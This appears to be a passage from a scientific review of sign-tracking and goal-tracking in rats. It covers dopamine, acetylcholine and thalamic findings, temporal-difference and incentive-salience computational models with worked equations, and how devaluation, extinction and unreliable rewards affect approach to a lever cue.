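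Alternatively, dopamine may support learning in one part of the accumbens and motivation in another. Dopamine release differs between the core of the accumbens and the *shell* that partly surrounds it. *The causal role between phasic midbrain dopamine signals and learning*, a review, describes recordings in which dopamine in the core varied with the uncertainty of a reward, much as models of prediction error predict. When rats worked for sugar, a cue triggered more dopamine release in the shell than in the core, and the release in the shell lasted longer.

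*Nucleus Accumbens Shell Dopamine Preferentially Tracks Information Related to Outcome Value* compared dopamine at eight recording sites in the shell and seven in the core while rats saw cues signalling whether one or two pellets were available. Dopamine peaked at about the same level in both regions when the cue appeared, but only shell dopamine stayed raised throughout the cue and depended on the number of pellets. A lasting signal seems better suited to keeping an animal interested in a reward than to marking a momentary surprise. But the effect of pellet number could reflect either prediction or motivation, because a cue for two pellets also predicts a larger reward.

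Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens core seems to do more than drive learning. In *Nucleus accumbens core dopamine signaling tracks the need-based motivational value*, Aitken, Greenfield and Wassum (2016) report that dopamine in the core depends on how much a food cue is worth to the animal given its current need. When Saunders and Robinson blocked dopamine in the core, trained rats lost interest in the lever at once.

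Cells in the core respond during both kinds of behaviour. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign tracking and goal tracking are characterized by distinct patterns*, recorded from eight rats over seven sessions. Cells excited by the lever fired more before more vigorous responses, whether the rat went to the lever or to the cup. The cells' response to the pellet fell over training only in sign-trackers, as the dopamine response had. The core may therefore combine dopamine-dependent learning with a kind that does not need dopamine.

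*Dopamine in the dorsal bed nucleus of stria terminalis signals Pavlovian sign-tracking* (Gyawali, Martin and colleagues, 2023) links dopamine in a forebrain region other than the accumbens both to sign-tracking and to rewards that violate expectations.

### Weighing the readings

Heck and colleagues think these findings fit incentive salience better than prediction error. That is fair if the prediction-error account claims that dopamine is the brain's only teaching signal for reward. Incentive salience explains why goal-trackers can learn under a dopamine-blocking drug and why sign-trackers stop approaching the lever as soon as the drug takes effect. But if dopamine only made cues attractive, it would be odd that silencing it when the food arrives prevents sign-tracking, or that the dopamine response to the pellet shrinks as sign-trackers learn.

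Dopamine also responds to surprises that have no value for the animal. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was associated with reward. Dopamine in the accumbens tracked the rats' errors in predicting the second cue. Incentive salience alone can't account for this signal, because the rats had no reward to want at that stage.

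One compromise is that dopamine does carry a prediction error, but only one of the brain's learning systems uses it. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* proposes that the error trains a model-free system, which dominates in sign-trackers, while goal-trackers rely more on a model-based one. This accounts well for the drug results during training and for the silencing at the food. It can explain the loss of interest on the first drugged trial only if dopamine also affects how strongly a stored value influences behaviour.

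The compromise is weakest in its claim that model-based learning does not need dopamine. *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations* (Sharpe et al., 2017) tested learning about relations between neutral cues, which a system that only stores values cannot represent. Brief bursts of dopamine could produce this learning, and rats did not learn normally without them. Goal-tracking may depend less on dopamine than sign-tracking does, but dopamine still has a part in learning which events lead to others.

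The idea that the core and shell have different roles helps explain the recordings, but it poorly explains the effect of injections into the core. If the core only received a teaching signal, a trained rat should have kept approaching the lever for at least a few trials after an injection.

The evidence is best explained if dopamine both helps a rat learn to value the lever and helps turn that value into approach when the lever appears. The two hypotheses conflict only if each is meant to explain dopamine's role completely. The most firmly supported finding is that reducing dopamine's effects usually harms sign-tracking more than goal-tracking.

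### Receptors, acetylcholine and the thalamus

Rats could also differ in how strongly they respond to dopamine once it is released. Amissah and colleagues gave 47 rats quinpirole, which stimulates D2 receptors and makes rats run around, and divided them into two groups by how much they ran. The more sensitive rats later touched the lever more, though they visited the cup about as often as the others. Rats that were also sensitive to a drug that acts on D1 receptors had the highest sign-tracking scores, but there were only six of them.

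The more sensitive rats were also more active after a saline injection, so the test partly measured their general activity. But activity was only very weakly related to sign-tracking in the largest sample of rats, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Acetylcholine, a brain chemical involved in attention, also affects sign-tracking. In *Activation of basal forebrain cholinergic neurons promotes the attribution of incentive salience*, Rakowski, King and colleagues (2026) used a drug to activate acetylcholine cells in male rats before each of eight sessions. Sign-tracking increased more in these rats than in control rats, with no overall change in goal-tracking. In a ninth session without the drug, the treated rats' behaviour changed no more than the control rats' did. The extra acetylcholine had apparently changed what the rats learned, not just how they behaved while the drug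 was active.

Other results suggest that more acetylcholine doesn't always mean more sign-tracking. *Beyond dopamine* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which blocking either of the two main types of acetylcholine receptor reduced rats' interest in the lever. But blocking the transporter that supplies cells with the raw material for acetylcholine shifted goal-trackers towards the lever. Nicotine, which activates some acetylcholine receptors, has increased sign-tracking in some experiments and goal-tracking in others. Some of these effects probably work through dopamine, because dopamine cells have acetylcholine receptors.

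The same review describes a clearer link between dopamine and the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. Blocking their receptors in the ventral tegmental area made sign-trackers approach the lever less and reduced the dopamine release that the cue triggered in the accumbens.

The paraventricular thalamus is a small region near the middle of the brain that connects to the accumbens. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* reports that a food cue increases the region's activity in sign-trackers but not in goal-trackers. The paper proposes that signals from the hypothalamus excite this region, which then increases dopamine in the accumbens. Consistent with this proposal, damage to the lateral hypothalamus hinders the development of sign-tracking.

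Iglesias, Bhatti and colleagues therefore expected that suppressing the pathway from the lateral hypothalamus to the thalamus would reduce sign-tracking (*Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking*, 2026). In 54 male rats, suppressing it reduced goal-tracking but did not change sign-tracking. The effect came mainly from the 18 intermediate rats, and the experimenters detected none in the 13 sign-trackers or the 23 goal-trackers. They suppressed the pathway only after four training sessions, so the pathway might still help rats learn to approach the lever.

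## Computational models of how value attaches to a cue

If dopamine helps a rat both to value the lever and to act on that value, a full account has to explain how the value builds up and how it leads the rat to gnaw the lever. Most models start from *temporal-difference learning*, a rule that gives every situation a value and corrects that value using the reward prediction error. The value is an estimate of all the reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less.

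### How a lever gains value

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, set out the rule in two steps:

error = reward now + γ × value of next situation − value of current situation

new value = old value + α × error

The *learning rate*, α, is the share of the error that the animal corrects at once. The *discount factor*, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

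Suppose the lever is always followed by a pellet worth 1, with nothing of value after that, and the learning rate is 0.2. The lever's value starts at 0. The first pellet produces an error of 1, so the value rises to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8, so the value rises to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. The third raises it to 0.488. After ten pellets the value is about 0.89, and the next pellet would produce an error of only about 0.11. If the experimenter withholds that pellet, the error is −0.89 and the value drops to about 0.71.

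The middle term of the error, the value of the next situation, lets value spread to earlier signals. Suppose a light always comes on just before the lever, and γ is 1 for simplicity. On the first trial the light gains nothing, because the lever has no value yet when the light comes on. On the second trial the lever is worth 0.2, so the light gains 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. On the third the lever is worth 0.36, and the light's value rises to 0.104. The light gains value although food never comes straight after it. With more training the error moves to the earliest signal, as the dopamine burst usually does.

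The rule needs very little memory, because the animal only has to compare the reward it has just received with two stored numbers.

But a value of 0.89 only means that the rat's situation is good. That is no reason to touch the lever, since the pellet comes anyway. If the rat learned a separate value for each action, it should prefer to wait at the cup, where it can eat soonest. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes simulated rats that combined ordinary model-free learning with model-based learning. Each kind of learning led to a preference for the cup, so no weighting of the two could produce a sign-tracker. Explaining why a rat gnaws the lever therefore requires adding something to ordinary reward learning.

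### A built-in push towards the signal

In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) simulated an animal that learns which action brings the most reward. They added an inborn tendency to approach whenever the animal expects reward. The more reward it expects, the stronger this tendency.

They applied this to a pigeon on an omission schedule, where a peck at the lit key cancels the food. The pigeon learns three numbers: the average reward it gets after the light (v), the value of holding back and the value of pecking. The strength of each action is then:

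hold back = (1 − ω) × (value of holding back − v)

peck = (1 − ω) × (value of pecking − v) + ω × v

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the inborn push counts relative to what the bird has learned about its actions. The bird usually chooses the stronger action, and the parameter μ controls how consistently it does so.

Holding back always brings food and pecking never does, so with enough experience the two actions have values of 1 and 0. The strength of holding back minus the strength of pecking is then (1 − ω) − ω × v. For a bird with a weight of 0.8 that has recently had food on every trial, v is 1 and the difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With μ at 5, the bird pecks on about 95% of trials. It then loses most of its food, so v falls and the push to peck weakens. When v reaches 0.1, the difference is +0.12 and the bird holds back on about 65% of trials. Its behaviour settles between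 these extremes.

| Weight on the inborn push (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and gets food, once behaviour settles (μ = 5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

This simulated pigeon keeps pecking even though it has learned that pecking loses it food. That fits the experiment with red and white keys, in which pigeons pecked less at the key where pecking lost them food but did not stop. With a weight of 0.8, the equations predict pecks on about 62% of trials with the key where pecking loses food, and on about 82% of trials with the other key if it brings food equally often whatever the bird does.

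The omission experiments are a fairly weak test of the model, though. A weight between about 0.67 and 0.85 gives the pecking rates that Schwartz reported, and a much lower weight gives almost no pecking.

Dayan and colleagues expect the weight to be fairly high in most animals, because approaching signs of food has usually been beneficial over evolutionary time. They suggest that what people call willpower may be a process that lowers the weight when the push to approach does harm.

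#### Detours and drift

The same push can draw an animal off its route. Dayan and colleagues simulated an animal heading for food in a maze of 8 by 12 squares, then switched on a light elsewhere that had previously been paired with food. When the push had a low weight, the animal still went to the food. When the weight was high, the animal was drawn to the light from almost any starting point. At intermediate weights, the outcome depended on where it started.

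In experiments Wolfgang Köhler reported in 1925, dogs behaved somewhat like this when food was behind a curved fence. Dogs released far from the fence ran around it to the food, but those released close to it ran straight at the food and failed to get it.

The Brelands' raccoon and pigs are harder to explain, because they began well and got worse with practice. Dayan and colleagues suggest that an animal new to a task works out the consequences of its actions, so it can easily tell that rooting at a coin delays the food. With practice it relies more on stored values, which are less able to override the push. They did not simulate this change, but they point out that experimenters could test it by damaging the brain regions that support each kind of control.

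The model's main weakness as an account of sign-tracking is that the modeller decides in advance which action to boost. Pecking is the obvious choice for a pigeon at a lit key, but when a rat has a lever on one side and a food cup on the other, choosing the lever assumes what the model is supposed to explain and leaves out goal-trackers.

### A separate value for each object

*Modelling Individual Differences* can explain a preference for the lever without this assumption. Its simulated rats have two learning systems, and the second attaches value to objects rather than whole situations.

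When the lever appears, a simulated rat can go to the lever, go to the cup or explore. The first system is model-based. It learns which situation each action leads to and where the food is, then calculates each action's value by looking ahead. A rat that goes to the cup waits there and eats, but one that goes to the lever handles it and then has to walk to the cup to eat. With a discount factor of 0.8 for each step, going to the cup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and going to the lever is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The system's output is each action's *advantage*, which is its value minus the value of the best action: 0 for the cup and −0.128 for the lever. This system alone produces a goal-tracker.

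The second system is model-free and learns from errors, as in the lever example above. But each error changes only the value of the object the rat is attending to, and the object keeps that value wherever and whenever the rat meets it again.

The food cup is always present, and the rat lowers its value after checking it between trials and finding it empty. The lever is present only during the eight seconds before food, so the rat never meets it without a pellet following. The two objects therefore end up with different values, even though they are equally close to food.

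The model then adds the two systems together:

strength of action = (1 − ω) × advantage of action + ω × value of object

The weight ω sets how much the object values count. A rat with a high weight tends to go to the lever, and a rat with a low weight to the cup. A rat with a weight in between alternates between the two, as intermediate rats do. Both systems contribute to every choice, so the model does not need separate mechanisms for sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

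The object system also explains why the pellet kept triggering dopamine release in goal-trackers. Each pellet raises the cup's value, but each visit to the empty cup between trials lowers it, so the next pellet is always better than the cup's value predicts. A sign-tracker attends to the lever, whose value does not fall between trials, so the prediction error at the pellet shrinks.

#### Which parts of the model are necessary

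The modellers also tried four other combinations of learning systems, including a version of the built-in push from 2006 extended to the several steps of the lever task.

| Systems combined | Produces sign-trackers and goal-trackers | Matches dopamine recordings in both groups | Lets goal-trackers, but not sign-trackers, learn under a dopamine blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based and object values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
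| Ordinary model-free and object values | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ordinary model-free, with a push to the lever | Yes | No | No |
| Ordinary model-free, with pushes to lever and cup | Yes | No | No |
| Model-based and ordinary model-free | No | Not simulated | Not simulated |

Four of the five combinations could reproduce the split of the rats into groups, so reproducing it is weak evidence for any of them. The dopamine recordings are more informative because a model can reproduce them only if it gives the cup itself a value. To reproduce the drug results, a model needs a system that learns without dopamine prediction errors.

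The modellers chose the settings to match how often real rats approached the lever and the cup. They kept those settings when they compared the model with the dopamine and drug results, so the agreement is more impressive than if they had adjusted the model to fit those results too. But to get the best match, they gave each group of rats its own learning rate and other settings, as well as its own weight. When they varied only the weight, the model showed the same tendencies but matched the data less closely.

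Some results still do not fit the model. With a dopamine blocker in the accumbens core, the simulated rats lose interest in the lever only as they relearn its value, whereas real rats engaged with it less from the first trial. The simulated rats also do more goal-tracking under the drug because the model, unlike a real animal, has to act at every step, so weakening one action automatically strengthens the others.

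### Changing the time between trials

If the lever gains its advantage over the cup because rats visit the cup when it is empty, giving them less time for those visits should produce more goal-tracking. *Modelling Individual Differences* made this prediction without simulating it. Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) later simulated it in *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking*. They reduced the cup's value between trials by 1% to represent a short interval and by 10% to represent a long one.

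These cuts have a larger effect than it may seem because the simulated rat learns slowly, correcting only 3% of each error. The table shows the results of the equations if each object keeps the value it would reach in a rat that visited it on every trial.

| Interval | Value of lever | Value of cup at start of trial | Weight above which the lever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (cup loses 1%) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
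| Long (cup loses 10%) | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

A rat with a weight of 0.3 would therefore favour the cup with short intervals and the lever with long ones. These figures overstate the cup's value, since a rat that spends some trials at the lever has fewer chances to find food at the cup.

The interval hardly affects rats with very low weights on the object values, because their choices depend on the model-based system. When Cinotti and colleagues removed the influence of these values, changing the interval had little or no effect on behaviour. Long intervals therefore could not turn every rat into a sign-tracker, although short ones could turn a mixed group almost entirely into goal-trackers.

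Lee and colleagues (2018) designed an experiment to test the prediction, and Cinotti and colleagues report that shorter intervals favoured goal-tracking, as predicted. The rats also seemed to visit the cup less between trials when the intervals were short. The highest counts were about 20 visits with short intervals and 60 with long ones. Cinotti and colleagues read these counts off a graph and did not test the difference.

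The result supports the idea that objects have their own values. It does little to show whether rats combine these values with a model-based system, because a simulated rat with object values alone also shows the effect.

A longer interval between trials also makes food rarer over the session as a whole, besides changing the number of empty visits to the cup, so the lever carries more information about when food is coming. Pigeons peck a key more when food is scarce in the key's absence, and such scarcity could likewise make the lever more attractive even if the rats never looked in the cup. Earlier experiments had already found less sign-tracking with short intervals, so the direction of the result was not a complete surprise.

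Blocking access to the cup between trials while keeping the timing the same distinguishes these explanations. A rat that cannot reach the cup cannot find it empty, so the cup should keep its value. The model then predicts that goal-tracking will increase and that the goal-trackers' dopamine response to the pellet will disappear. If the lever is attractive only because food is otherwise rare, blocking the cup should make little difference.

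#### Is the weight a property of the rat?

In the model, ω is fixed for each animal, which makes sign-tracking a trait. A rat should then respond to two levers in much the same way, but the rats that Patitucci and colleagues trained with two levers did not. Either ω depends on the cue and the reward as well as on the rat, or the object values of the levers differed enough to hide a fixed ω.

If the weight is general, a rat that relies on model-free values when the lever appears should also rely on them in instrumental learning, when it has to make a series of choices to earn food. Experimenters can check this by giving the same rats both tasks and estimating model-free and model-based learning separately in each. A correlation between the tasks would mean that the weight describes how the animal learns more generally, and not only how it responds to levers.

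### When the body's needs change the value

Every model described so far stores a value and changes it only when the animal meets the cue or object again, so none can explain why rats that had avoided the salt lever approached it once they needed sodium, before tasting salt again. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) tries to capture this kind of sudden change. In its model, the stored value stays the same, but the cue's value when the animal meets it also depends on the state of the body at that moment.

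The adjustment uses a number called κ (kappa), which is 1 when the animal's state is the same as in training. It rises above 1 when the animal needs the reward more and falls towards 0 when it needs it less. Each appetite has its own κ, so a need for salt changes the pull of a salt cue and leaves a sugar cue alone. In the simplest version, the pull of a cue is:

pull of cue = κ × reward expected straight after it + γ × value of what comes later

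Because κ multiplies only the reward that comes next, a change of state should mostly affect the last cue before the reward. Zhang and colleagues checked this in rats that learned a fixed sequence of two cues and then sugar. If sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.8 and κ is 1, the first cue has a pull of 0.8 and the second a pull of 1. Raising κ to 3 leaves the first cue's pull at 0.8 and increases the second's to 3.

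The experimenters raised κ by giving some rats amphetamine, which stimulates the dopamine system, on the day of the test. Other rats had earlier received repeated large doses that made the system more reactive, and some had both treatments. They recorded from cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens. The treatments mainly increased the cells' response to the second cue. Even without the drug, the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue than during the first.

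The result is hard to explain as new learning about a better reward, because the rat would first have to taste the sugar in its new state. However, the result depends on treating these cells' firing as a measure of wanting, and the equation was built partly with such data in mind.

#### Why multiplying fails for salt

Multiplying works well for sugar but badly for a reward that starts out unpleasant. In the simulations of Zhang and colleagues, the learned value of very salty water settles at −1.3. Suppose that a shortage of sodium raises κ to 5:

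multiplying: 5 × (−1.3) = −6.5

adding: −1.3 + log 5 = −1.3 + 1.61 = +0.31

A positive number times a negative number is always negative, so multiplying makes the salt lever five times as repellent just when the rat needs salt. Adding the logarithm of κ can carry the value past zero. (The logarithm of 1 is 0, so an animal in its usual state still has its usual value.)

A negative κ would also change the sign, but it would reverse the order of the rewards. Suppose that weak, medium and strong salt solutions are worth −0.5, −1 and −2. Multiplying by −1 would make the strongest solution the best of the three instead of the worst. Zhang and colleagues argue that animals usually keep their order of preference when a whole group of rewards becomes better or worse. Adding the same amount to each value preserves that order.

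The model therefore includes both rules, and uses addition when a reward changes between bad and good. It can describe the salt results, but only because the modeller already knows that the value will change sign. A rat would need a way to choose the rule before tasting anything.

#### One reward with several attributes

Smith and Read (2018), in *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models*, get the reversal from multiplication alone. They assume that salty water has more than one attribute and that a separate bodily need multiplies each. It supplies sodium, which is good, and a strong solution also threatens to leave too much salt in the blood, which is bad:

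pull = sodium need × sodium supplied + need to avoid excess × danger of excess

They give the moderate solution a sodium value of 0.5 and a danger value of 0, and the strong solution a sodium value of 1 and a danger value of −1. The need to avoid excess stays at 2. When the need for sodium is 1, the strong solution scores (1 × 1) + (2 × −1) = −1. When the need for sodium is 3, it scores (3 × 1) + (2 × −1) = +1.

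| Sodium need | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The strong solution changes from repellent to attractive between the first two rows but remains less attractive than the moderate one, matching the salt data. In the last row it becomes the more attractive one, as it does whenever the sodium need is above 4. Smith and Read acknowledge this and reply that no living animal is likely to reach such a need. They chose the numbers by hand to show that the reversal from repellent to attractive is possible, so their reply depends on how high a rat's sodium need can actually get.

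Their explanation is more satisfying than a switch between two rules because it doesn't require a single bad taste to become good. The solution always had the good attribute, and the need for sodium makes that attribute count for more. But the rat has to store the attributes of the reward separately, because it could not tell from a single learned value of −1 that the strong solution contains anything it might one day want.

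### Looking ahead to the reward

Dayan and Berridge argue that the κ equation already depends on a model of what leads to what, which a model-free learner does not have. To apply the right κ, the animal must know that the lever leads to salt, because a lever that leads to quinine could have the same stored value of −1.3. The animal must also separate the next reward from later ones, which it cannot do from a single stored total.

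Their alternative is to let Pavlovian learning be model-based from the start. The animal learns what tends to follow the cue, and when the cue appears it adds up the current worth of each thing it expects:

value of cue now = current worth of what it brings + γ × current worth of what probably comes next + …

Later terms shrink further because each extra step multiplies them by another factor of γ. In the salt experiment, only the first term matters. The salt lever brings a salty taste, and if that taste is worth −1.3 normally and +0.3 when the rat is short of sodium, the lever's value changes as soon as the need does, without any relearning. The sugar lever brings a different taste, so its value stays the same.

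The figure of +0.3 is the difficult part, because these rats had only ever found the salty water disgusting. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet proposed a full algorithm for this step.

Rats whose neocortex has been surgically removed can still come to value a salt cue when they need sodium, so this may not require anything like deliberate thought. A lever paired with salt might partly reactivate the brain's response to the taste of salt, so whatever a sodium shortage does to that taste would also affect the response to the lever. This would be a weak form of stimulus substitution, and it fits rats' positive facial reactions to the salt lever before any salt arrived.

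A model-based animal can also behave as if it has only a stored value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that an animal's expectation may lose detail with long training, so that a cue for one particular food comes to mean just "tasty food". They call this *defocusing*. If that food later makes the animal ill, the vague expectation may stay attractive and keep the animal responding to the cue. Persistent responding would then be poor evidence that the animal has forgotten, or never learned, which kind of reward the cue predicts.

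This idea makes the theory harder to test, since a model-based account can now explain both animals that adjust at once and animals that do not. Dayan and Berridge propose testing it with a wider range of rewards. A cue that means "tasty food" should make a hungry animal work harder for other foods, but have less effect on how hard it works for water or a drug. A cue with only a stored value should make the animal work harder for all of them.

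The models differ most in how they explain sign-trackers. In *Modelling Individual Differences*, a sign-tracker follows the value stored for the lever, while a goal-tracker looks ahead to the reward. In Dayan and Berridge's account, looking ahead to the reward can itself make the lever attractive. The salt experiment favours their account, at least for salt, because its sign-trackers approached the salt lever as readily as its goal-trackers did.

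The two accounts could be combined by including in each object's value a record of which reward it has preceded. The cup would still lose value between trials, and the lever's value could still change with the animal's needs. But a sign-tracker would then know as well as a goal-tracker which reward follows the lever, and the weight between the systems would describe only which object attracts the rat.

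## Whether the cue keeps its pull when the reward changes or stops

If the lever attracts a sign-tracker only because of the food it predicts, its pull should disappear when the food loses its value. Devaluation tests have produced conflicting results, partly because the experiments differed. Experimenters can also withhold the food or make it unreliable to see how long the lever keeps its pull.

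### Spoiling the food in another place

Morrison and colleagues gave rats 7 or 15 sessions with the lever, then made them ill after a drink of sugar water in their home cages. One illness was enough to make many of them stop drinking sugar water completely, but the rats' interest in the lever did not drop. The researchers tested this by presenting the lever 20 times without sugar. They analysed only the first ten presentations, before the missing sugar could itself change the rats' behaviour much.

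The rats that had fallen ill after drinking pressed the lever more than they had in training. The comparison rats, which the experimenters made ill a day before giving them the sugar water, did not reliably change how much they pressed. The increase came from the goal-trackers, which had more time for the lever because they visited the cup less, so it doesn't mean that disgust made the lever more attractive. Among the rats that favoured the lever most, neither the 12 that had fallen ill after drinking nor the 12 comparison rats reliably changed their pressing.

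Few of these lever-favouring rats were sign-trackers in the usual sense. Morrison and colleagues split their sample at the median score of −0.47, so a rat just above it would count as an intermediate by the standard cut-offs. But the result doesn't depend on the split. Among the rats that had fallen ill after drinking, the score before the illness accounted for 40% of the variation in how far the score moved afterwards, compared with almost none among the comparison rats.

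The lever-favouring rats also kept visiting the cup after the sugar had made them ill. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the cup can become attractive in itself to such rats. If so, a visit to the cup doesn't always mean that a rat is thinking ahead to the food.

*Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015) supports the same conclusion. Its rats first learned that a light came before food, and then that the food made them ill. The experimenters then turned the light on again, and only afterwards trained the rats with a lever to find out which were sign-trackers. The future sign-trackers had not cut back their visits to the food cup when the light came on, but the other rats had. Both groups had learned equally well that the light meant food and that the food caused illness. The difference therefore seems to lie in how a rat uses what it knows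 rather than in anything special about levers.

*Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* also reports that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats.

### Letting the rat eat its fill

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the rat eat as much of it as it wants. The effect wears off, so they can test the same rat more than once. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020) let 48 male rats eat for an hour before a test of ten lever presentations without food. On one day the rats ate the pellets that the lever signalled, and on another they ate ordinary chow. They were full both times, so any difference between the tests had to come from having eaten enough of the pellets in particular.

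After five training sessions, the 15 goal-trackers responded less when they were full of pellets, but the 19 sign-trackers did not. After 17 sessions, the sign-trackers also touched the lever less when they were full (P = 0.035). By contrast, when rats press a lever to earn food, their pressing usually becomes less sensitive to the food's value with long training.

Over the same period, the goal-trackers had shifted their responding towards the lever. Keefer and colleagues expected them to become insensitive to the food's value during this shift. Their total responding still fell when they were full of pellets, so a rat that gnaws the lever can evidently still be influenced by the food's value.

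The early result for sign-trackers is less certain than the late one, because a test with 19 rats could miss a moderate drop. In *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway Makes Sign-Tracking Sensitive*, a larger group of about 75 rats with limited training made fewer lever contacts when they were full of the pellets (P = 0.002). That analysis pools all the rats, so goal-trackers and intermediates may account for much of the drop.

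The main result of that experiment was that sign-trackers became sensitive to the food's value when the experimenters suppressed a pathway from the amygdala to the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. Suppressing a pathway can't teach a rat which food follows the lever, so the sign-trackers must already have known this, and something must have kept the knowledge from affecting what they did.

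### Spoiling the food where the lever appears

Keefer and colleagues trained another 38 rats for 17 sessions, then twice made half of them ill after they ate the pellets in their home cages. The sign-trackers went to the lever as before, although long training had made sign-trackers sensitive to being full. The other rats responded less.

Yet two other laboratories had found that illness did reduce sign-tracking. According to Keefer and colleagues, Cleland and Davey saw this in 1982 after more than 25 training sessions, and Derman and colleagues saw it in 2018 in rats that had 12 sessions with each of two levers. In both experiments, the rats ate the food and fell ill in the chamber where they had been trained with the lever.

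Amaya, Stott and Smith (2020), in *Sign-tracking behavior is sensitive to outcome devaluation in a devaluation context-dependent manner*, examined whether it matters where the food is devalued. In their first experiment, 16 rats had 12 sessions with one lever that signalled pellets and another that signalled nothing. Half of the rats then fell ill after eating pellets, twice in a transport box and then twice in the training chamber. In a test without food, these rats pressed the food lever less than before, while the healthy rats did not. The change in pressing differed between the groups by an estimated 32 presses a minute (P = 0.006).

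After two illnesses in the transport box, the rats had begun to refuse pellets there, but they ate more again when the experimenters first offered them pellets in the training chamber. They had apparently not learned that pellets were bad outside the box, which may help explain why the place matters.

| Experiment | Training with the lever | How the food lost its value | Effect on sign-tracking |
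|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | 7 or 15 sessions | One illness, home cage | No drop |
| Keefer and colleagues | 5 sessions | Full of the pellets | No reliable drop |
| Keefer and colleagues | 17 sessions | Full of the pellets | Drop |
| Keefer and colleagues | 17 sessions | Two illnesses, home cage | No reliable drop |
| Amaya and colleagues | 12 sessions | Four illnesses, the last two in the training chamber | Drop |
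| Derman and colleagues | 12 sessions with each of two levers | Five illnesses, training chamber | Drop |
| Duffer and colleagues | 7 sessions | Four or five illnesses, training chamber | Drop to near zero |

The last row comes from *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects* (Duffer, Gillis and Morrison, 2023). It is especially useful because Morrison also led the 2015 experiment, and both used male rats of the same strain. Seven sessions were enough for the rats to lose nearly all interest in the lever, so this loss doesn't require long training.

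In these experiments, rats that fell ill in the training chamber also fell ill more often, so the effect of place can't be separated from the effect of the number of illnesses. Amaya and colleagues later compared illness inside and outside the chamber directly and found that place mattered. Sign-tracking fell when the rats' aversion carried over to the chamber and stayed high when it did not.

Rats that have been sick in a chamber may come to dislike all of it, including the lever. To test whether this explained the drop, Amaya and colleagues made some rats ill in the chamber without giving them any pellets. They concluded that illness in the chamber could not by itself account for the drop.

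They believe that place can reconcile the conflicting results: rats that kept gnawing the lever did so because, as far as they knew, the food in the chamber was still good. That may be true of some experiments, but it doesn't fit the results Keefer and colleagues got when they made rats ill in their home cages. About three hours after the lever test, they offered their rats pellets in the training chamber, and the rats that had fallen ill after eating pellets ate far fewer than the others. Sign-trackers avoided the pellets as much as the other rats did, so their aversion had carried over to the chamber even though the lever still attracted them.

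Keefer and colleagues think the difference lies in how much a rat has to infer. A rat that is full of pellets feels full when the lever appears, whereas one that fell ill in its home cage a day or more earlier has to connect the lever with the pellet and the pellet with the illness. On this account, sign-trackers can refuse a pellet they associate with illness when it is in front of them, but the lever doesn't readily remind them of that association. The account doesn't by itself explain why being full made no reliable difference to sign-trackers after only five sessions.

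The change of place between illness and test also cannot explain why sign-trackers and goal-trackers differed. Goal-trackers became ill in the home cage and met the lever in the chamber, just as sign-trackers did, yet they responded less. The evidence best fits a difference of degree, in which weak devaluation changes goal-tracking but often has no effect on sign-tracking, while strong devaluation reduces both.

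### When the food stops coming

Instead of spoiling the food, an experimenter can withhold it while the lever keeps appearing. Psychologists call both this procedure and the fading of the response it produces *extinction*. Ahrens and colleagues found that sign-trackers keep approaching the lever for longer than goal-trackers keep approaching the cup, which Heck and colleagues cite as a sign of reduced flexibility. The title of the Ahrens paper describes sign-trackers as resistant to "Pavlovian but not instrumental extinction", so they are apparently no slower than other rats to give up an action that used to earn a reward.

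Sign-tracking resists the loss of reward, but it can still weaken. In Morrison and colleagues' study, rats that had not been put off sugar water showed no reliable drop in lever-pressing over ten presentations without sugar. But in Duffer and colleagues' rats, sign-tracking and goal-tracking both diminished over 25 presentations in a single session. In Saunders and Robinson's study, sign-trackers with blocked dopamine also slowed down within a session when they got no pellets.

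Duffer and colleagues recorded from nerve cells in the accumbens core during extinction. Cells that the lever excited responded less and less as the rats lost interest, though this decline was slightly more gradual in sign-trackers. Cells that the lever inhibited responded as strongly at the end of the session as at the start. Duffer and colleagues suggest that these inhibited cells may help preserve a dormant link between lever and food, which could contribute to the later return of responding.

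### When the food is unreliable

Rats respond *more* to a cue that food follows inconsistently than to one that it always follows. Heck and colleagues list several experiments with this result and note that other species show the effect too. If the pull of a cue such as a lever were simply its stored value, the opposite should happen. When a pellet worth 1 follows the lever on half of the trials, the learning rule of the previous section keeps the lever's value around 0.5 instead of letting it approach 1. The lever should then attract rats less than one that food always follows.

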